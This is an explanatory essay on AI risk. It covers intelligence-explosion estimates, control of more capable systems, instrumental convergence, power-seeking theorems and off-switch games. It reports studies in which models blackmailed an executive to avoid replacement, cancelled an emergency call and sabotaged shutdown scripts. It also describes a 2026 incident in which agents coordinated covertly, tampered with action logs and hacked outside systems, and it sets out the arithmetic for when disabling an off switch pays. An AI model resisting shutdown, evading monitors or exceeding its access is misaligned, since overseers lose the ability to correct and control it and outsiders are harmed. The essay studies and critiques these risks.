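In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues set out the evidence on that question in *What if automating AI R&D [research and development] triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Barto (a co-founder of reinforcement learning), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less.

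In the feedback loop, AI systems do more research tasks and do them faster as they improve. This in effect enlarges the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code, because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

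Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words, that OpenAI alone can generate: about 10¹³ a day. In one set of research tasks, a model used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, and nobody knows whether that is true. Also, 20 million researchers would not be 20 million times as useful as one if many of them had the same idea.

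Four frictions could slow the loop:

- Diminishing returns: researchers make the easy discoveries first, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- Compute and data: experiments need chips, and models need something to learn from.
- Tasks that are hard to automate: a few jobs that only people can do may hold up all the rest.
- Time: some steps, such as long training runs, take months however many researchers there are.

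### Returns to research effort

For diminishing returns, Chan and colleagues use a standard model from economics. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Once AI systems do all the research, better software also supplies more labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The proportional growth rate of A then varies as A^(λ−β), so it rises as A grows if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

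The ratio λ/β is r, the "returns to research effort". Progress accelerates when r is above 1, continues at the same rate when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1. Good's argument holds only if r stays above 1 for some time, and Chollet in effect argues that it will not.

The simplest case is λ = 1, in which the quality of software grows in proportion to cumulative research effort raised to the power r. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to ten doublings, which multiply quality about a thousandfold. It assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training.

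| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 20 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 28 months |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | about 15 months |

The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of three central estimates that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. On average, these data give λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

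A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make research go more than two and a half times as fast, although Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate effort. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 makes the tenfold acceleration take about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to λ, but it requires r to be above 1.

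The data do not establish that r is above 1. The 90 percent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of them include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates are probably biased upward. Companies were rapidly adding chips in the years the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may be due to hardware. But most estimates also omit improvements in post-training and in the software tools around AI models, and including these would raise r. The number of researchers is also a guess, based on Ho and Whitfill's count of people who had published papers.

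Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, because the formula would otherwise produce infinite progress in a finite time. But nobody knows how far AI could advance before then.

### Compute, data and slow tasks

Developers test a new method by training models with it, which takes chips. Chan and colleagues report that the limited evidence suggests software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this constraint by themselves, because they would reduce the computing needed for experiments and for the largest training runs in the same proportion. A useful experiment would still take up the same share of a company's chips.

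The bottleneck matters less if small experiments show what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from small training runs, but the benefits of some methods appear only in large ones. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, brings much larger gains with plenty of compute than with little. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether small experiments are a good enough guide. They suggest that policymakers consider requiring companies to report the relevant data to governments and outside auditors.

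Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer supply new text fast enough to sustain even today's pace. In mathematics and programming, models can make up for this by attempting problems and learning from whether they succeed. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. Biology lacks this advantage because experiments are slow and their results uncertain.

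Tasks that resist automation matter because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did 90 percent of a research project instantly and the remaining 10 percent took people as long as before, the project would go ten times faster, and no improvement in the AI's share could speed it up further. An explosion would require AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks. A theoretical model that Chan and colleagues cite shows that this could happen if automation advanced quickly enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks will continue to resist automation.

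Time may be the hardest constraint to overcome. Large training runs can take three months or more. In the table's fastest case, the tenth doubling would take only about a week, so developers would have to achieve it without a new run of that length, perhaps by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training or by making training much more efficient. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can achieve.

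### What Anthropic reports from inside

Companies can observe the loop more directly than outsiders can. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, presented data on how far the company's model, Claude, had taken over its own development. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

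Claude was strongest when someone else had set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 the best result averaged about three times the original speed, and by April 2026 it was about 52 times. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

In a more open-ended project, two researchers spent about a week studying how a weaker model might reliably supervise a stronger one, and closed 23 percent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

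Judgement was harder to measure. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was judged better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic relied on another of its own Claude models to judge the answers in the main test.

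Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress may stall, which they think unlikely. AI may do most of the work while people still choose the direction, which is where they think Anthropic is heading. Or AI systems may design their own successors, leaving people mostly to check the results. Anthropic fears that in this third future, small faults in today's models could grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control. It wants the world to have the option of slowing down, and expects that it would slow down itself if other leading developers verifiably did. It argues that a pause by one company would do little except change who is in front.

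Some academics were unimpressed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train", according to Scientific American. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he saw no real cause for concern and expected AI simply to keep progressing. Anthropic has an interest in making its product sound powerful, but its figures include results that count against its case, such as the 20 percent.

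### Whether AI can invent new methods

If AI systems can only carry out other people's ideas, human researchers remain the bottleneck. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can develop better methods themselves, using 140 tasks from 12 areas of machine learning. Each task asks an agent to improve one component of a learning system and show that the improvement also works in other settings and at other scales. The agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and they tuned existing methods more easily than they invented new ones.

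A smaller test from July 2026 had a similar result. Researchers gave AI agents two questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, attributes the rejections to a lack of creativity and judgement. It adds that compute limits and the need for real-world experiments might slow progress even if agents overcame those weaknesses.

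AI systems have since produced new ideas in mathematics that had escaped people for decades, so a general inability to invent cannot be the whole explanation. Part of it may be that a computer can check a proof quickly, whereas a new training method has to be tested in expensive experiments. Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that the field rarely depends on great ideas. Inventions such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a good deal before it learned to invent, though by Amdahl's law the work still left to people would limit the overall speedup.

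### What researchers in companies and universities expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the automation of AI research. Twenty named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The idea that it would worsen other dangers by bringing them all closer at once came up in 18 interviews, the fear that society could not adapt in time in 17, and the concentration of power in six.

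Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but many doubted that the process would be explosive. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Fifteen distinguished thinking of a good experiment from carrying it out, and often expected the thinking to be harder to automate. One doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical.

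Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another proved wrong. Academics recalled decades of broken promises in AI, and one said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants also noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress. The two groups may therefore disagree as much because of who chooses each job as because of what they know.

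The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14 percent agreed to take part, some of them on the recommendation of other participants. Twenty out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to the field. The interviews also took place before the advances of 2026. At the time, one company researcher wondered when an agent would manage a task that takes a person 40 hours, and guessed that it might take another five doublings.

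### Control by the less intelligent

Even a very fast intelligence explosion would be less alarming if people knew how to control machines more capable than themselves. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says there are few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, and the only good one he knows is a baby controlling its mother. He also considered Covid when he put the question to Lazarus, but ruled it out because a virus disrupts people's lives without being in charge of them.

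A gap in expertise does not by itself make control impossible. Ministers with no scientific training direct nuclear physicists, and elected governments command armies that could overthrow them. They can do this without being cleverer than the people they govern because they control budgets, make laws, can dismiss people and can ask rival experts to check one another's work. But physicists and generals are human. None of them is better than everyone else at everything, and they have salaries, reputations and freedom to lose. Chan and colleagues argue that institutional checks of this kind work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

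Developers hope to use the same method by having AI systems check other AI systems, but this is a useful safeguard only if the systems do not collude. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight of this kind as an unsolved problem. In the OpenAI escape of 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation from one another coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

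The baby is a poor example of control. A baby can make its mother feed it, but it cannot correct, stop or replace her, and she decides where it lives and what medicine it takes. It is safe because she cares about it. Hinton adds that this arrangement took a lot of evolution to produce, even though mother and baby do not differ much in intelligence. He nevertheless proposed it as a model in August 2025, when he suggested giving AI "maternal instinct", with superintelligent systems as the mothers and people as the babies (Fortune, 2025). If this worked, people might be safe, but they would have lost control in the strict sense.

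Domestic animals show the same distinction. A cat gets food, warmth and medical care from a more intelligent species, and may teach its owner to open doors. But the owner decides whether it breeds and when a vet puts it down. Farm animals rely on people just as much but usually fare much worse, because the weaker species' welfare depends on what the stronger one wants from it.

Hinton often uses another animal, comparing humanity to someone who has a cute tiger cub and cannot be sure that it will not want to kill them when it grows up. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) quotes this as his way of making people feel the danger. A grown tiger is dangerous because it is stronger than its owner, though less intelligent, so the comparison is confused as an argument about intelligence. It does show that intelligence is not the only source of power, which may count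 in people's favour, because an AI system needs chips and electricity, and for now people control both. Hinton doubts that this control would be enough. When Lazarus asked whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, he answered by paraphrasing HAL, the computer that refuses its crew's orders in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Chess programs are a harder case for Hinton. They are far better at chess than anyone alive, yet their users can switch them off at any time. Superiority therefore threatens control only in the skills that matter for keeping or escaping it, such as planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. A system could lack some of these skills and still be superhuman in mathematics. Chan and colleagues note that if AI becomes superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes so generally, society will have more time to respond.

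Hinton's claim about precedent therefore holds in a modest form. Less capable people can control more capable ones through institutions when the gap is limited, but nobody has shown how to do it when the gap is wide and covers nearly every skill. None of these precedents, however, involves a weaker party that built the stronger one, chose what it learned and could test it before release. Hinton accepts that this gives people some influence, but less than they might suppose, because developers do not write a network's behaviour line by line. He compares training an AI system to bringing up a child, whom parents can reward and punish but influence mainly through example. Nobody would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, he points out, yet companies train chatbots on all the text they can get. He considers it crazy to say either that everything will be fine or that the machines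 will inevitably take over.

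## Machines that pursue the wrong objective

A machine more capable than people would endanger them only if it worked towards something they did not want. Researchers who worry about objectives think this could happen without malice or a bug in the program. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, and a machine acts on what they stated. Researchers call an objective misspecified when it differs from what people had in mind.

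### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a factory whose program maximises the production of bottles. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

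Wiener thought that speed made the problem much worse. He wrote that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. An off switch doesn't help if people realize too late that they need to press it. Machines that learn are even harder to follow. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, the checkers programs of the time could beat the people who wrote them.

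His gravest example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on a series of real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene in time had better be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

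### The boat that kept circling

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, describes a harmless case from a video game. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it, but they assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

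Designers often give small rewards along the way because they make a task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) explains that in CoastRunners these rewards changed which strategy was best. Circling earned the most points, so a more skilful program would only have circled more efficiently.

Thorstad (2026) mentions other cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical review of the arguments in this field. One program was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. A machine can also learn the wrong goal from a reasonable reward. Researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, and when they moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

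### Russell's general argument

Stuart Russell thinks these result from a mistake in how his field defines its task. Designers give a machine a fixed objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. If the objective leaves something out, a more intelligent machine produces a worse result.

Russell describes the problem mathematically. Suppose the state of the world depends on n variables but the objective includes only k of them. A machine that optimises the objective has no reason to leave the other variables alone, and will often push them to extreme values if doing so improves any of the k. Russell's example is a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read all the medical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person because that is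 the quickest way to test the compounds. The objective included the time to a cure but omitted the health and consent of the test subjects. A designer could add those two, but would also have to think of everything else people care about.

Thorstad objects that developers no longer give machines their goals as bare formulas. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already outdated, what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. Modern language models do understand instructions much as people do, so they are unlikely to misread a request in the way Russell's example describes. But developers still train these models using scores, and they can only use scores they can compute. A model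 that can explain what people want may also fail to act on it.

### Why nearly any goal favours staying switched on

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that even a harmless goal could lead to dangerous behaviour, using the example of a robot that plays chess. He later summarised the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016). A robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on, because "being turned off means that you play no chess". He remarked that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this logic, though members of his audiences had stood up and screamed at him.

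Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that besides staying switched on, the chess robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It could also spread copies of itself widely, so that losing one would matter less. Researchers call the tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same sub-goals instrumental convergence.

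The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a machine completes its task 99 percent of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off first. Its chance of success is

0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891,

or about 89 percent. If it can disable the switch at no cost, its chance rises to 99 percent. The task itself does not appear in the calculation, so the result is the same whether the machine is proving a theorem or making tea. Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

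Disabling the switch may be risky, however, because people might catch the machine tampering and shut it down. Tampering then raises the machine's chance of success only if the chance of getting caught is below the original 10 percent. A system therefore does better to leave the switch alone unless it can hide its tampering well, so good behaviour from a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one with the same goal would behave. A machine also does best to comply if its objective penalises disobedience by more than about a tenth of the value of success.

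An early critique, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), questioned whether the argument applied to real programs, objecting that a program's goals have no meaning outside the options it searches through. That is true of ordinary chess software, which considers only moves on the board, but less true of an AI agent that can run code and use the web.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this is not enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe must also show that machines would pursue power, and would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, believes they would. MIRI's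 *The Problem* (2024) calls superintelligence very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and predicts human extinction if researchers build it with anything like present methods.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of Omohundro's argument into mathematics. It models the world as a finite set of states. A machine moves between states and collects the reward attached to each one it visits. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. In this model, being switched off is a state the machine can never leave.

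Suppose, for example, that a machine can end up in one of three states, Off, A and B, which have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Off has the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, and in the other four the optimal policy keeps the machine on. If there were 99 states in which the machine stayed on, Off would have the highest reward in only one percent of assignments.

Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Suppose there are two sets of final states, and the larger would contain the smaller if its states were relabelled. Whatever rewards the states start with, at least half of the ways of reassigning them that make one set better than the other make the larger set better. For policies that maximise average reward over the long run, this means that avoiding shutdown is better under most goals. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over"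 state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average reward a machine could get from it across many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a machine that can reach only one state gets 1/2 on average, while a machine that can choose the better of two gets 2/3. More options give a machine more power in this sense, and it benefits from them even without an instinct for survival.

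The theorem applies only to optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments. It also counts possible goals, but designers choose rewards deliberately, so their choices may not be typical. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal machines would gather resources at other agents' expense.

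Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the machine can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, so the danger would be easy to remove. If one replies that a clever machine would treat all those states as much the same as being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the machine will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

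Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, has since become a critic of such arguments. In an essay on his website, TurnTrout, he regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" to proving power-seeking theorems. He explains that in reinforcement learning, the reward sets how strongly an algorithm adjusts the network after each output, which does not imply that the finished network tries to obtain reward. Counting the possible outcomes also does not predict what training produces. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers with only 992 examples, and it learned to add numbers it had not seen, even though almost none of the possible rules that fit those examples would get even half of the other sums right. Turner still worries about people who turn models into agents and set them to work on large projects.

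### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines objectives that they treat as certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) works out why this might help. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and leave the human free to switch it off.

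Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best to let the human decide, because the human will stop the plan only when it is bad. The working switch is worth 4 points to the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot has a positive incentive to leave the switch working if the human chooses rationally and the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The chess robot has no such incentive, because it treats its goal as certain and learns nothing from a person who reaches for the switch.

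### When deferring stops paying

People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, the average value of deferring falls from 6 to 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 percent sure of its plan, acting yields 9 and deferring yields 9.5 − 10e, so the human must be wrong less than 5 percent of the time. In this example, the robot defers only if the human is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch. Such a condition for deferring is worrying if machines become much more capable than people, though people may remain the better judges of what they want. A machine that is mistaken but confident in its plan will not defer either.

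Making the robot very uncertain does not solve the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will keep waiting for human approval and become too inefficient to be useful. Designers therefore have to trade human oversight against efficiency, and a company that sells agents has a commercial reason to make them ask for approval less often.

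The result also depends on where the robot can learn what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. If the robot has other sources of the same information, it may do better to disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. Their example is an assistant that helps someone delete files. The user's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the two, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

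| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So even a machine that fully shares the aims of a perfectly rational person may do best to bypass that person sometimes. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the human more information makes the machine defer less.

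In the game, the robot already aims to serve the human. In practice, developers would have to train both that aim and the uncertainty into a network, and they cannot yet look inside it to confirm that they succeeded.

### Models that face replacement

Since 2025 researchers have tested whether language models behave like Omohundro's chess robot. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In some versions the firm had also adopted aims that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, but the threat of replacement alone could lead to blackmail.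 With neither the threat nor the conflict, models almost never misbehaved. Some models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o could not reveal this gap between moral understanding and conduct.

A more extreme scenario put the executive in a server room with a failing air supply and let the model cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models canceled it.

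In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether AI models would interfere with being shut down. A model worked through a series of mathematics problems and was told partway through that a script would soon shut down its computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 trials. When instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

Critics call these scenarios contrived, and Anthropic described its own as artificial. The fictional firm's emails made the affair obvious and left the model little choice except to use it for blackmail or accept replacement. If models were only playing the part that the story suggested, however, one would expect more blackmail when they recognised a test. Claude Opus 4 instead resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which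 it stated that it was being tested.

The objection is stronger against Palisade's result. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The resistance may therefore have come from ambiguity about which of two instructions mattered more. That is an example of Wiener's problem, since people had not said clearly what they wanted, but it is weak evidence of any tendency to self-preservation.

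### The intrusions of July 2026

The OpenAI escape, which the company disclosed in July 2026, happened during a test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could attack computer systems. *Your AIs don't do what you want* recounts that the models put great effort into looking for a way out instead of solving the test problems, and that they reached the answers on Hugging Face's servers.

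Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). ABC News adds that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests for cyberattacks, because otherwise it could not have measured their skill. An ordinary customer's model might have refused at the start. The relaxed safeguards explain why the models were willing to attack computers at all, but not why they attacked computers outside the test. The test environment was isolated, which should have prevented those attacks whatever the models were willing to do.

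The OpenAI case resembles the boat more than the chess robot. The models pursued a high score by a route their testers had not intended, which researchers call reward hacking, and this can be explained without supposing that they were trying to survive or gain power. But they also got access to other people's computers because it helped with the task, and instrumental convergence predicts this kind of sub-goal. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep operating outside their owners' computers and form networks that are hard to contain.

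Developers increasingly run agents in groups, where reward hacking could in principle spread from one agent to another. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted might conclude that the task allows cheating. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore find little cheating but still see a lot of it when hundreds work together.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, rejects the idea that intelligent machines would seek control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with him for the view that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two go together in our evolutionary history. In his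 view, natural selection gave social animals a drive for survival and status, but engineers can leave that drive out of a machine.

Russell answered him in an online debate the same year. He described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The optimal policy is to press the button, although the robot feels no hatred and has no survival instinct. LeCun replied in effect that no competent engineer would build a robot with that objective alone. Designers would add rules against harming people and correct mistakes as they appeared.

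A machine needs no inborn drive to make the off-switch calculation, so the absence of one does not refute the argument. But the argument does assume a machine that pursues one goal and gives no weight to anything else, and LeCun, like Thorstad, can fairly say that nobody has to build such a machine. LeCun is also confident that problems can be corrected later, by the trial and error engineers usually rely on, but that won't help if the first serious mistake can't be undone.

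The experiments of 2025 also suggest that a model could develop self-preserving behaviour without evolution or an explicit goal. Language models learn from text by people, who mostly want to stay alive, and from a good deal of fiction about machines that resist shutdown. A model could reproduce that behaviour even if no engineer intended it. Nobody has established that this happened in Anthropic's tests, but the possibility makes it harder to assume that a model will lack a drive nobody programmed.

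### Why Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio had heard these arguments for years before he acted on them. In 2023, he wrote on his blog that he had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but ChatGPT had convinced him that it might be only years away. He also admitted that he had delayed partly because researchers want to feel good about their work and so tend to ignore evidence that it could do harm. He worried about the world his children and grandson would live in.

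Bengio's main reason is close to Omohundro's. According to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he thinks it is dangerous to build machines that are much smarter than people and "have their own preservation goals", because they would in effect compete with humanity. Their training on human language could also make them good at persuading and manipulating people. He cites experiments in which a model chose a person's death over giving up its goals, which fits Anthropic's server-room scenario. He expects major risks within five to ten years, possibly sooner.

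Bengio adds that extinction, or the destruction of democracy, would be so bad that even a 1 percent chance is unacceptable. Taken alone, this argument would justify almost any restriction, and Sunstein would ask about the risks of the restriction itself. Bengio's proposals are more limited. He wants independent outsiders to examine companies' safety methods and researchers to develop a kind of AI that has no goals of its own to protect.

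In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to build what he calls "Scientist AI". According to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*, this system would make statistical predictions about the world but not take independent action. For instance, it might estimate whether an agent's planned action would cause harm, and people could use the estimate to stop the agent. LawZero began with $30 million, which he expected to pay for about 18 months of basic research. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors spend tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it on making agents more capable.

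## Systems that nobody can fully inspect or certify

Bengio fears machines that have goals of their own to protect. Many engineers object that companies deploy powerful AI systems without the evidence of safety that people expect for a bridge, a railway, an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. Their objection applies even if the systems have no goals of their own and no superhuman ability.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports this complaint from early signatories of the pause letter. Andrew Barto said that a civil engineer with a new design "won't just build a bridge and let the public try it". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, called the industry's methods "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine running a railway on the motto "move fast and break things". Alessandro Saffiotti, a roboticist based in Sweden, said that developers were building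 systems too complex for them to understand or control, and that people might still use these systems where lives depend on them.

### What a bridge has that a chatbot lacks

Engineers show that a new bridge is safe before anyone drives across it. They start from a specification, such as the traffic and wind the bridge must bear. They use the mechanics of steel and concrete to explain why the design meets that specification, and they check the explanation with tests under realistic loads.

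The explanation also makes each test more informative. The computer scientist David Parnas pointed out in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the strain. If a bridge holds under 10 tonnes and under 40, an engineer can be confident about 25. Engineers can't make the same inference about a computer program, because changing one character of the input can make it execute different instructions. Chip designers avoid this problem by building circuits from many copies of small parts, which they can test exhaustively. Software has little repetition and far too many possible states for anyone to test them all.

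Neural networks combine continuous and discrete behavior. Their internal arithmetic is mostly continuous, but they receive and produce text made of separate words, and rewording a request may turn a refusal into an answer. When an agent acts on its own output, changing one word can change the command it carries out.

Developers also lack an exact specification of how a model should behave. They can write down that it should be helpful and should not assist criminals, but they cannot turn this into a rule that settles every case. Without such a rule, they cannot prove mathematically that a model does not assist criminals, even though AI systems now write long proofs that computers can check. A proof can only show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement.

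### A resignation in 1985

Parnas was writing about the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a project to shoot down missiles with a network of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit. It began after President Reagan asked American scientists in March 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The system's software would have had to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and direct the weapons, all within minutes.

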